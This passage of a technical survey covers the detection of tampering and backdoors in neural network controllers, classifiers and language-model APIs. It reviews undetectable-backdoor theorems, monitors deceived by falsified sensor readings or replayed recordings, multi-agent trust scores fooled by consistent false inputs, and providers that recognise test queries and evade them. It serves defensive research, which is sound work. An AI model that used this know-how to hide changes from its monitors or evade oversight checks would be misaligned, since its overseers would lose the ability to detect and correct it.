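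Adding tests lowers the attacker's guaranteed chance of escaping detection, but slowly. In the first theorem, the allowance for failure is proportional to the number of tests, so the 95.6% guarantee would fall to zero at about 57,000 tests. Even then, the tests might not catch the change, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on the attacker's chance of success.

These theorems apply fairly directly to controllers because they cover systems whose output is a real number, although the experiments used image classifiers. A drone, however, has far fewer than 200 inputs. If its 15 inputs are used directly as the representation, with exact placement and otherwise the same settings, the formula guarantees 99.7% against 2,500 tests for a trigger at the edge of the region the tests cover, but guarantees nothing for a trigger a third of the way from the centre to the edge. A trigger outside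 the region always escapes. For a small controller, how far out the tests reach therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. All this assumes that the altered system cannot detect which inputs are tests.

### Searching freely

Instead of using a fixed list of inputs, the owner could choose each input based on the previous answers and compare every answer with a reference copy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this can fail too. In their setting, a client outsources the training of a classifier with two possible answers. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it flip the answer to any input by changing that input slightly.

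Their black-box theorem covers inspectors who can query the model but not read it. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and practically all modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every training method has a backdoored counterpart for which no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input where the backdoored and original models differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the inspector may query both models as often as that running time allows. Reading the backdoored model's code may show that something is wrong with it, but still does not reveal an input where the models differ.

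This is the most serious result against output-only checks, because it holds even when the tester has a perfect reference copy and can choose any input. It does not rule out exhaustive search, which works when there are few possible inputs. A controller without memory that reads two 8-bit sensors has 65,536 possible inputs, which a tester can try in 11 minutes at 100 per second. One with 15 input variables at 100 levels each has 10³⁰, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion per second.

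*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit using statistics rather than cryptography. Without information about the adversary, no detector can work against every adversary, unless the data can take very few values. Specific detectors can still work against specific attacks. Triggers are harder to search for in controllers that respond to a history of inputs than in classifiers. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which studies agents trained to compete against each other, notes that a trigger for such an agent can be a sequence of continuous actions of unknown length.

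### Inspecting the weights

Even an inspector who goes beyond outputs and reads the weights can miss a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored version from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. This white-box result requires stronger assumptions than the black-box one. For one kind of network, certain lattice problems, the basis of much post-quantum cryptography, must be hard. For the other, sparse PCA must be hard, which is the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

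Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. Honest and backdoored models, weights included, come from probability distributions so close together that no test can separate them with more than a small advantage. With n inputs and a first layer of width m, that advantage is roughly √(m/n). The theorem places three constraints on the network:

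- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the inputs.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range.

The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a distant one that produces almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. Honest models contain these pairs too, so an inspector has no unusual behaviour to find. A controller with this weakness might fail to respond to a difference in its measurements, but this gives the owner less power than making it issue a chosen command. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors was weak in practice, because an outsider could efficiently find stronger manipulations without the key.

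The drone network does not meet the first constraint, because its first layer expands 15 inputs into 64 units and uses weights learned in training. A controller that works from camera images would be a more likely candidate. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended computational undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

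These white-box theorems concern a buyer who receives a finished model and has no honest version to compare it with. An operator who hashed the weights before the change can detect it by hashing them again, however well the change imitates honest training. The theorems become relevant to that operator if the tampering happened before the first hash, because the backdoored model would then match it.

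How the backdoor got in also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training data. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those labels, so can a defender's model. A defender who can read the weights and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result. However, the defender must already have examples of triggered inputs, and the proof does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly, as normally happens in a silent change to stored parameters.

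### From classifiers to controllers

Nobody has proved the 2022 theorems for continuous controllers in a feedback loop. The black-box result probably carries over in some form, since "no efficient search finds an input on which the outputs differ" makes as much sense for motor commands as for yes-or-no answers. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) showed in simulation that a change to a wheeled robot's controller can stay dormant in normal driving and then disrupt the robot's motion, but it proved nothing about whether a tester could find the change.

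The feedback loop may give a controller some protection that a classifier lacks. In the running example, a single command that is wrong by 1 shifts the plant by 0.5, and the intended controller soon corrects the shift. A dormant change must therefore stay active for many samples to do damage in such a plant, which gives a monitor more chances to detect it. This protection disappears when a single command is irreversible, such as one that opens a relief valve.

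Noise can also disrupt a trigger that arrives through the sensors. A loan applicant can type exact digits into a form, but wind and sensor noise make it hard to bring a drone to an exact state. An attacker who can write a digital setpoint avoids this difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds noise deliberately, by averaging the model's answers over randomly shifted inputs. It neutralises triggers that differ from ordinary inputs by much less than the shifts, but an attacker who knows the size of the shifts can plan for them.

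A defender can instead judge each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender uses the model's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to this one, and becomes suspicious if the actual answer differs. With unlimited computing power, this works if the change affects a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of models as the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Waiting for a rare change to show up is hopeless, but rarity helps this defender because a rarer change leaves more of the model's other answers intact.

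The proof requires a random trigger, and the defence fails if the attacker chooses it. Efficient defence also fails for general programs under cryptographic assumptions. The paper defines a version for real-valued outputs in a remark but does not analyse it.

In the theoretical work closest to continuous control, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The correct function must be close to a linear function or a polynomial, the distribution of inputs must have a known form, and the model must be accurate on most inputs. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median over several lines, ignoring the model's own output there. For a linear controller with K = 1, queries at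 deviations of 0.5 and 1 return −0.5 and −1, which extrapolate to −2 at a deviation of 2, even if a backdoored model would output a different command there.

The basic method can magnify errors by 20 times the number of inputs, so guaranteeing a 15-input controller's command to within 0.1 requires answers accurate to about 0.0003 on most inputs. The method also repairs only rare alterations. If an alteration makes the gain 0.2 everywhere, extrapolation reproduces 0.2. Engineers also seldom need a neural network where the right control law is nearly linear.

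### When the monitor's measurements are false

So far the monitor has read true signals. Now suppose an attacker can falsify them to hide K = 0.2 from a reference copy. When the true deviation is 1, the altered controller commands −0.2. If the monitor receives a deviation of 0.2, the reference copy also commands −0.2. At the next step the true deviation is 0.9, the command is −0.18, and the false reading has to be 0.18. The falsification shows up in the plant's residual, because a command of −0.2 should have taken a deviation of 0.2 to 0.1, not 0.18.

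An attacker who falsifies both the measurements and the commands that reach the monitor can replay a recording of a healthy control loop, much as the Stuxnet worm replayed normal sensor readings. No output-only check can detect a change hidden this way. Most attackers would control only some of the signals, so it matters how many false signals a monitor can tolerate.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) answers this question for runtime assurance, where a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a verified fallback. The monitor lets the untrusted controller run while the plant's state is inside a "trigger set" and switches to the fallback once the state leaves it. (This trigger set is unrelated to a backdoor's trigger.) The attacker can write any values to up to q measurement channels, and the monitor is not told which ones. The untrusted controller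 may behave in any way, so the theorem covers every kind of change, including dormant ones.

With no measurement noise, such a monitor keeps the plant safe against every attack of this size if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the quantity on which safety depends. Control theorists call this property sparse observability. The "only if" half also assumes that the controller can steer the plant into the condition that the false readings conceal.

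Thermometers on a tank show why the number is 2q. Suppose three read 90, 90 and 20 degrees. If at most one is false, the tank is at 90. If two may be false, the tank could be at either temperature, because both readings of 90 could be false. Five thermometers are enough to tolerate two false ones, because the three correct readings outnumber them. In general, q false channels can mislead the monitor when at most q channels contradict them, because those channels could be the false ones instead.

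When sensors measure different things, the number of false sensors a monitor can tolerate depends on what each one measures and what the monitor must know. For example, a train might have three position sensors and two speed sensors. The monitor can calculate speed from successive positions, but it can't calculate position from speed readings alone. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so a monitor that must know both quantities can tolerate one false sensor. It can't tolerate two, because removing four might leave only a speed sensor. If the safety condition is just a speed limit, any one remaining sensor is enough, so the monitor can tolerate two false sensors.

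### Narrower questions and trusted counters

Al-Eryani found the same effect in a model of a mobile network with six cells in a ring, where a learned controller shifts load between neighbouring cells. The monitor reads six channels based on reports from handsets and two counters that the base stations compute internally. How many false channels it tolerates depends on the safety condition:

| Safety condition | False channels tolerated |
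|---|---|
| No overload in any of the six cells | 1 |
| No overload in one particular cell | 2 |
| No overload in two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| No overload in three particular cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| Limit on the total load | 3 |

Monitoring the total works best because the disturbances that an attacker can hide on this ring raise the load in some cells and lower it in others, so they cancel in the sum. However, it does not protect any single cell from overload. The improvement also depends on the layout. Across 32 simulated networks, switching to the total raised the tolerable number in 78% of cases, but it never did so in chains where load passes only one way.

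Better measurements can help the monitor more than narrowing the question it has to answer. An attacker with several handsets can influence what those handsets report but cannot write to a counter inside a base station. With three such counters, the monitor tolerates two false channels if any channel can be false, and all six handset channels if only those can be false. In the second case, it can ignore the handsets' reports because the three counters determine the state by themselves. Two counters, as placed in the reference network, do not determine the state, and the monitor still tolerates only one false channel.

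The placement of counters can matter as much as their number. On this ring, two adjacent counters tolerated two false channels, while two counters far apart tolerated only one. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result, so an operator has to calculate the tolerance for each network.

### Monitors that read only messages

One proposal for networks run by several AI agents is to score each agent's trustworthiness by how well its messages match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor cannot tolerate even one false channel. It uses only messages and models of the agents, so an attacker can tamper with every input, and the monitor has no independent measurement that would expose false ones.

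In a simulation, five agents received false measurements and correctly reported what those measurements implied. Their reports agreed well enough that no trust score fell below 0.48, on a scale where a sound agent scores 1, even as the load climbed to 35 times its safe limit. When only one agent's report was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The method therefore catches a single faulty agent but fails when the whole group receives consistent false measurements. Giving the agents access to trusted counters would help, provided that those counters determine the safety-relevant quantity on their own.

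### Noise and imperfect attackers

The exact equivalence in Al-Eryani's theorem holds only without noise. Under bounded noise, a more cautious monitor can check every state compatible with the readings and hand over if any lies outside the trigger set. It never misses a dangerous state, because the true state is always among those it checks. In one noise-free simulation, a monitor that used a single compatible estimate, which the attacker could choose, never handed over, and the state reached 53 times its limit. The cautious monitor handed over at step 13, with the state at no more than 58% of the limit.

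The drawback of the cautious monitor is unnecessary handovers. An attacker can force a handover at any time, so the attack causes an outage instead of an accident. Too much noise also forces handovers, even without an attacker. In the reference network, the monitor could leave a healthy controller running with a noise bound of 0.03 but not with one of 0.1.

An error in the plant model can also make the tolerable number look higher than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number from one to three. The true network has an exact symmetry that makes certain disturbances undetectable. The slightest error breaks this symmetry, so those disturbances leave a trace in the fitted model, but real noise would mask it. An operator should count only disturbances whose trace exceeds a stated minimum.

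Al-Eryani's main construction assumes that the attacker knows the plant exactly, and errors in the attacker's model help the defender. With a 1% error, traces appeared on honest channels and led to detection in 92% of trials; with a 0.5% error, they led to detection in 76%. However, the theorem assumes a linear plant and a fixed set of false channels, and an attacker who keeps switching channels can defeat some arrangements that withstand a fixed set.

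*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) turned the same idea into a condition for detection. The attacker observes a plant, builds a model of it, and sends invented states to a controller that learned by trial and error. The controller estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. If the invented states follow the wrong probabilities, the rewards and states that come next will, on average, disagree with those estimates. The detector raises an alarm when the disagreement is larger than the controller's learning error could explain.

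This works reliably exactly when the smallest disagreement caused by the attacker's errors is large enough relative to the limit on the controller's error. If the controller values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, the disagreement must be more than 3.8 times that limit. An attacker with a perfect model causes no disagreement and escapes detection. If the attacker's model is imperfect, the controller needs a learning time proportional to the attacker's. The proof covers plants with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees detection only in the long run, and the attacker may steer the real plant to failure before then.

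## Experiments: testing neural networks for tampering with chosen inputs

The impossibility results concern changes that someone has carefully hidden. Retraining, compression and bit flips are cruder and usually alter a neural network's outputs on many inputs, so a tester can often detect them with a few well-chosen inputs.

The tester starts with the intended network, searches for inputs whose answers depend strongly on the parameters, and records those answers. After deployment, the tester sends these inputs, called test queries, to the running network and compares the new answers with the record. If the network is deterministic, a single different answer proves that something has changed. It doesn't show whether an attacker, a fault or an authorised update caused the change, so the tester has to record new answers after every authorised update.

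Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers and language models hosted in the cloud, where the owner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights. The experiments below all used such models, not controllers.

### How many queries a test needs

Suppose a change alters the answers to a fraction p of the test queries, independently of one another. The chance that n queries reveal it is c = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, rearrange this to give the number of queries for a chosen chance of detection:

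n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If a change flips the answers to 40% of chosen queries but only 5% of ordinary inputs, a tester needs 10 chosen queries or 90 ordinary inputs for a 99% chance of detecting it. The same calculation applies to waiting for a rare input to turn up in operation, except that the tester raises p, the chance that each input reveals the change, by choosing the inputs.

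The value of p must be specific to the change in question, not an average over likely changes. If half of all likely changes flip the output on 80% of queries and the other half flip none, the average is 40%. But ten queries would detect only about half of the changes, and a thousand would detect no more.

### Sensitive samples

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, gave a formula for choosing the inputs. Write the network's output as f(W, x), where W stands for its parameters and x for the input. If a small change Δw is made to the parameters, the output shifts by approximately the derivative of f with respect to W, multiplied by Δw. The tester doesn't know Δw, and so looks for an input at which the derivative itself is large:

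S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

S(x) is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. An input with a high S(x) is called a sensitive sample. In the running example, the command is −Kx, so its derivative with respect to K is −x and S(x) is x². The most sensitive input is the largest deviation the tester can use, and the least sensitive is zero, where the plant normally rests.

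A high score doesn't guarantee that an input will reveal a particular change. For the controller with one gain for position p and another for speed s, S is p² + s², so the input p = 1, s = −2 scores 5. But this input doesn't reveal a change that raises the first gain by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, because the two effects cancel. The tester therefore needs several different queries.

He and colleagues started from ordinary images and adjusted the pixels step by step to increase S, stopping before the image looked odd. They counted only the last layer's weights in S. If a unit's output is zero for some input, the weights leading out of it have no effect on the answer, so that input can't be used to test them. They therefore selected images one at a time, each time choosing the one that activated the most units not yet covered. In one face-recognition network, ten images chosen this way activated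 3,296 of 4,096 units.

Detection worked well even when the network returned only its top label. In one test, the face-recognition network was trojaned to misidentify anyone wearing a particular trigger. One image detected this change in 94.1% of trials, and three images detected it in every trial. For a traffic-sign network retrained to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples detected the change in 99.97% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. Compressing a network's weights from 32 bits to 8 was harder to detect, with one image succeeding in 50.3% of trials and ten in 99.96%. When the network also returned its second and third choices, one image was enough to detect each of these changes in every trial. The 10,000 trials varied the choice of images but not the tampering, so these rates are weaker evidence about other changes.

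### Inputs near a decision boundary

A classifier's label changes only when another class gets the highest score, so the scores can change a good deal while the label stays the same. Inputs near a decision boundary, where two classes are almost tied for the highest score, therefore reveal smaller changes to the parameters.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested ways to detect tampering on devices whose memory an owner cannot easily reach. They trained three networks to read handwritten digits, then tampered with each by rounding its weights, setting small weights to zero, retraining it on 300 images or embedding an ownership mark. With 100 queries of each type, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label under any of these changes, compared with up to 86% of images that the researchers had altered just enough to cross a decision boundary. Random patterns of black and white pixels were the second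 most effective overall, although making them requires no knowledge of the network. Someone who tampers with a network tries to preserve its answers to realistic images, but its answers to meaningless ones can still change.

The random patterns were also tested on a trojaned digit reader. About 45.6% of them changed label, compared with 5.2% of ordinary images. At those rates, a 99% chance of detecting the tampering takes 8 queries with random patterns and 86 with ordinary images.

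The queries still missed very small changes. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights to zero, accuracy on 10,000 test images fell by 0.02 percentage points, but none of their 100 queries changed label. A slightly lower cut-off changed weights without affecting accuracy at all. An owner might not mind such a change in a digit reader, but the test does not show how the altered network behaves on inputs outside the test set.

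Newer methods search for decision boundaries more directly. IBSF (2024) searches for images on which several classes are about equally likely. SDBF (2025) also searches for near-ties, but selects for steep boundaries, where the scores are large and a small change in the weights is more likely to break the tie. PublicCheck (2023) uses a generative model to alter an image until its predicted label just changes. MiSentry (2024) creates a set of modified networks and searches for images on which their outputs differ from the original's.

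Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared these four frameworks with a version of the 2018 sensitive samples. For each of the nine pairings of three network designs with three image datasets, they made 30 modified networks, five for each of six kinds of change, or 270 in all. They measured how often the label changed for 500 test queries from each framework and for 500 genuine images. The table gives the average rate for four of the six kinds of change and, in brackets, the number of queries needed for 99% detection at that rate, according to the formula above.

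| Change to the network | Genuine images | Sensitive samples | *SDBF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light retraining of the last layer | 0.24% (about 1,900) | 0.01% (about 46,000) | 21.36% (20) |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.33% (196) | 0.03% (about 15,000) | 48.01% (8) |
| Backdoor added by retraining | 6.44% (70) | 30.61% (13) | 79.42% (3) |
| Weights rounded to 4–8 bits | 21.09% (20) | 18.76% (23) | 66.39% (5) |

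The largest counts are rough because 0.01% is about two changed labels in 22,500 comparisons. Still, the sensitive samples did much worse than the 2018 results suggest, and for three of these four changes they did worse than genuine images. A likely reason is that a large derivative moves the scores but doesn't necessarily bring any two of them close to a tie.

The backdoor row is consistent with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, which concern backdoors built to leave no other trace. Retraining on poisoned images is less precise and shifts decision boundaries throughout the input space.

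### Language models as the network under test

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random, according to the model's probabilities. An unaltered model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer does not prove that the model has been altered.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, recorded a set of permitted tokens for each query instead of one answer, and raised an alarm if the deployed model produced a token outside the set. Their queries are sensitive samples, chosen to make the signals entering the last layer large. That layer multiplies these signals by its weights, so the derivative with respect to the weights is essentially the signals, just as the derivative of −Kx with respect to K is −x. This takes much less computation than finding derivatives for billions of parameters. With five queries,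 the method detected retraining, compression and backdoors at least 99.2% of the time.

In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for randomness, because a query whose answer varies anyway causes false alarms. They chose inputs that maximise the sensitivity of the output's entropy, a measure of its randomness, minus a multiple of the entropy itself. A further test separates tampering from a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Detection reached 98.8% with five queries when the model had been retrained very lightly.

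Hu and colleagues also state a bound on false alarms that is too low. They claim that the chance of an answer other than the most likely one is at most the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For two equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound is 6%, but the true chance is 50%. The entropy without the division is a valid, weaker bound, so the reason for preferring low entropy still holds. Their sequential test controls false alarms separately.

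Changes to a language model are much easier to detect from its token probabilities than from the text it generates. Some services return the logarithm of each likely token's probability. These values vary slightly between requests because other requests processed at the same time affect the rounding. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) averaged each token's values over ten readings from the original model and ten from the model under test, then took the mean difference between the two sets of averages. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the readings between the two groups many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much.

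One experiment tested the method on 290 modified versions of five models. The query was the single letter "x", which nobody had optimised for sensitivity. A modified model scored higher than an unmodified one 91.5% of the time, and prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point. The method could detect a single step of retraining. Hourly tests would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of one commercial model, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only text.

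Near-ties become useful again when a service returns only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens share the highest score. At a temperature of 0.001, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If a change to the weights raises one token's score 0.01 above the other's, its probability rises to 99.995%. If one token had already been ahead by 1, the same change would have no visible effect. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect at an exact tie and nearly impossible to detect without one.

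Finding such prompts requires no access to the model's internals. The researchers send each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. On modified versions of nine models, the method scored 0.9. The numerical method had scored 0.915 on the same measure, but with a different set of models. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the nearest rival that reads only text. The researchers have also used both methods to monitor commercial services, but could seldom confirm that a model had changed.

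### Why sensitive queries stand out

Hoque and colleagues object that what makes a test query useful also makes it unlike an ordinary input, and they quantify this in a theorem.

A change to the network is drawn from a fixed collection of possible changes. For each input x, let s(x) be the probability that the change flips the network's answer on x. Let F be the population of test queries and G the population of genuine inputs. The margin D is the average of s over F minus its average over G. The total variation distance TV between F and G is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that a test query falls in the set and the probability that a genuine input does. TV is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

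The theorem states that TV is at least D. To prove it, take any threshold t between 0 and 1 and let A(t) be the set of inputs for which s(x) is greater than t. Since s(x) lies between 0 and 1, it equals the fraction of thresholds that lie below it. The average of s over a population is therefore the average, over all thresholds, of that population's share in A(t):

D = ∫₀¹ [F(A(t)) − G(A(t))] dt

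By definition, the difference in brackets never exceeds TV at any threshold. Its average can't exceed TV either, so D ≤ TV.

In the example with flip rates of 40% and 5%, D is 0.35. The best possible rule for telling the two populations apart would then be right at least 67.5% of the time, counting both populations equally, where guessing would achieve 50%. Hoque and colleagues estimated the margin for each framework from their 270 modified networks:

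| Source of test inputs | Answers that changed, on average | Margin over genuine images |
|---|---|---|
| *SDBF* | 49.4% | 0.423 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.387 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.223 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.137 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 0.059 |
| Genuine images | 7.1% | – |

These margins depend on the mix of changes. The theorem holds for any collection of changes, so the tester can't choose a favorable one. For backdoors alone, the margin of *SDBF* was 0.73, and its queries differ from genuine images by at least that much however the network later changes.

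Hoque and colleagues found that a provider who knew which framework the tester used could recognise the test queries and make them no better than genuine inputs at detecting tampering.

A tester can avoid the problem by using genuine inputs, for which D is zero, but 99% detection then takes 90 queries instead of 10. A compromise between the two offers little advantage over genuine inputs. When Hoque and colleagues designed queries to resemble genuine images more closely, the flip rate fell to 7.2%, almost the same as for genuine images.

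### Commands instead of labels

Small parameter changes are easier to detect in a controller that outputs motor commands than in a classifier, because they can shift a command slightly without being large enough to change a label. In the running example, a single query with a deviation of 1 reveals a gain of 0.9, because the command is −0.9 instead of −1. The original sensitive-sample formula, which performed poorly with labels, suits these controllers because it measures how much the output changes when the parameters change. Near-ties are useful mainly for controllers with on-off outputs. If someone lowers a thermostat's switching point from 19.0 to 18.8 degrees, only test readings between those two values reveal the change.

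Sensitive inputs are needed again when readings are noisy. Suppose each reading of the command has a random error of 0.1, and the tester wants to detect a gain of 0.9 with 99% probability while allowing one false alarm per million tests. By the standard formula for comparing an average with a known value, a test deviation of 1 needs 53 readings, and a deviation of 3 needs 6. The tester must read the command before any limit clips it, since clipping can hide the difference.

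A digital command usually has no such noise, and queries to a small controller take very little time. The drone network of Hegre and colleagues takes 93.4 microseconds per pass, so 90 queries take only about 7 milliseconds longer than 10, and even 46,000 would take only 4.3 seconds. An operator of such a network therefore has little reason to limit the number of queries, and can replay thousands of genuine inputs from earlier flights and add inputs for conditions the aircraft has never encountered.

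The unfamiliar conditions are the more valuable part, because they supply excitation that a reference copy on live data might never receive.

Even a large number of queries can't prove that the parameters are unchanged. The drone network has 3,236 weights and biases, and each query returns four commands. For small changes, 808 queries impose at most 3,232 conditions on the parameters, so some change always leaves all the recorded answers the same to a first approximation. A flipped bit is very unlikely to produce such a change, but an attacker who knows the queries could search for one. Even a much longer list of queries can miss a dormant change.

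The objection of Hoque and colleagues is weaker when the operator controls the input channel. In their setting, an outside provider receives the queries and decides what to send back. In a plant, the operator's own software can pass an input straight to the network and read its output. A network with corrupted weights processes a test input like any other, although an attacker can still design a dormant change that doesn't affect the outputs for likely test inputs. If an intruder controls the software around the network as well as its weights, or if a vendor hosts the controller remotely, the operator is in the same position as a cloud customer.

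### Keeping test inputs away from the actuator

A test query to a controller can move the plant if the actuator carries out the resulting command, whereas a test query to a classifier returns a wrong label at worst. In the running example, a test deviation of 3 produces a command of −3, which would push a plant at rest 1.5 units away from its setpoint. The most sensitive inputs are often the most dangerous because, for a linear controller, they also produce the largest commands.

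Testing is safest when the plant is stopped and the actuator is disconnected. But if tests run only then, a change made just after one test goes undetected until the next, so with daily tests an altered controller can run for almost a day.

The software can test the network during operation by running it a second time in each cycle on a test input, comparing its output with the record, and then discarding the command. On the quadcopter, one extra pass would raise the share of available time the control loop uses from about 9% to 15% and allow 650 queries a second. These tests do not disturb the plant, unlike test signals that engineers inject into a running loop.

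The second pass must read the same stored parameters as the first, since otherwise it may test an intact copy while the live one is corrupted. The tester should also read the command after every stored number has been applied to it. The software on the InnoCube satellite multiplies the network's outputs by a stored maximum torque, so a test that read the outputs before this multiplication would miss a halved maximum. The software must also reliably discard the test command, because an error that sent it to the motors would make the monitor a hazard.

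A test input can change the stored state of a controller with memory. If a PID controller receives a test deviation of 3, it adds 3 to its accumulated error, and its later commands will be wrong even though the test command never reached the actuator. The software must therefore save the controller's memory before each query and restore it afterwards. It must also start every test from the same recorded memory so that the outputs are comparable.

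Recorded answers are of little use when an AI agent replaces the gains every second, because each authorised update makes the record obsolete. The operator can instead test the agent's language model with the methods for language models described above. A periodic query could reveal that the provider had retrained or replaced the model. It would miss poisoned memory or planted instructions in the agent's working context, unless the test query included that context.

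## Experiments: detecting altered parameters in working control loops

A monitor can check a controller from its everyday measurements and commands, without feeding it test inputs. Researchers have tried this on a simulated power grid, a car's braking controller and a small water-treatment plant. The controllers were all conventional, either PID controllers or programs of fixed rules, so the results apply most directly to conventional controllers whose gains an AI agent sets, and only by inference to neural network policies.

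### Recovering a control law from its signals

A monitor needs the intended control law to recognise a wrong command, but an outside security firm may be unable to get it. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they dealt with may not share their controller code even with contractors.

The method reconstructs the control law from recorded inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes formulas, software simulates each one and compares its output with the recorded commands, and the network learns to propose formulas that fit better. A penalty on long formulas discourages fitting to noise. PID control involves integrals and derivatives, which make formulas in terms of time clumsy, so the search uses transfer functions. In a transfer function, dividing by s stands for integration and multiplying by s for differentiation.

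Once the monitor has a formula, it uses it to predict commands from live inputs. It averages the absolute difference between the predicted and actual commands, smooths the result, and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. The method assumes that the sensor readings can be trusted.

The altered-parameter test used a simulated system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady, with settings modelled on Great Britain's grid. Its PID controller drops the integral term when the error exceeds 0.1. From 180,000 samples of normal operation, the method recovered both of the controller's modes and estimated the switching point at 0.0979. The researchers then shifted each of the three gains by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor flagged 99.3% of the samples recorded with altered gains, and 99.8% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates,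 was 0.9955.

These were large changes. The published control law implies intended gains of 2.1 for the present error, 0.6 for the accumulated error and 1.2 for the rate of change. Random shifts of this kind have an average size of 0.8, which is larger than the smallest gain. Small changes would be much harder to detect because the recovered law is slightly wrong. For slow movements it behaves as if the gain for the accumulated error were 0.64 instead of 0.6, and for very fast ones its response is about 8% too weak. An altered gain would have to differ from its intended value by more than these errors to be detected reliably.

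The reported rates also imply a false alarm on roughly one or two healthy samples in a thousand, which is far too many for a loop that runs many times a second. Even this figure is favourable, because Zhou and colleagues tried every threshold and reported the one that scored best on the test data, whereas an operator has to choose one beforehand. Detection was fast compared with the length of the attacks. Only 0.7% of the altered samples went unflagged, so the delays together took up at most 0.7% of the time the gains were wrong.

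Among the detectors that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, those that modelled the controller did much better. Two neural networks trained to predict the controller's commands scored 0.97 and 0.93, while four detectors that learned only what normal data look like scored between 0.70 and 0.77. Those four were hardly better than flagging every sample, which would have scored about 0.71, and one of them did flag nearly every sample.

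### Running the plant's own program

If the operator has the control program, a monitor can run it instead of reconstructing it. Two teams did this for the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, a scaled-down plant that purifies up to five gallons a minute in six stages. Each stage has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets valves and pumps.

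*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) describes Scadman, a monitor that merges the programs of all six PLCs into one. A simple model of the water predicts each tank's next level from its inflow and outflow. In every cycle, Scadman compares the reported sensor readings with these predictions. It then runs the merged program on the readings and checks whether the real PLCs issued the same commands.

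Suppose someone raises the stored level at which a PLC closes a tank's inlet valve. When the water passes the intended level, the merged program closes the valve but the real PLC leaves it open. If the altered PLC falsely reports a closed valve, the mismatch appears in the physical measurements instead, because water keeps flowing in. Scadman can still detect this as long as an uncompromised PLC in the plant reports a measurement that the extra water affects, but an attacker who controls every PLC can supply a consistent set of false readings.

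Small errors in the water model would cause false alarms near a switching point, since the merged program might act slightly sooner or later than the PLC. Scadman therefore runs the program on the reading and on values a small margin above and below it, and accepts any command that one of the three produces. But it also accepts a stored switching level that someone has moved by less than this margin.

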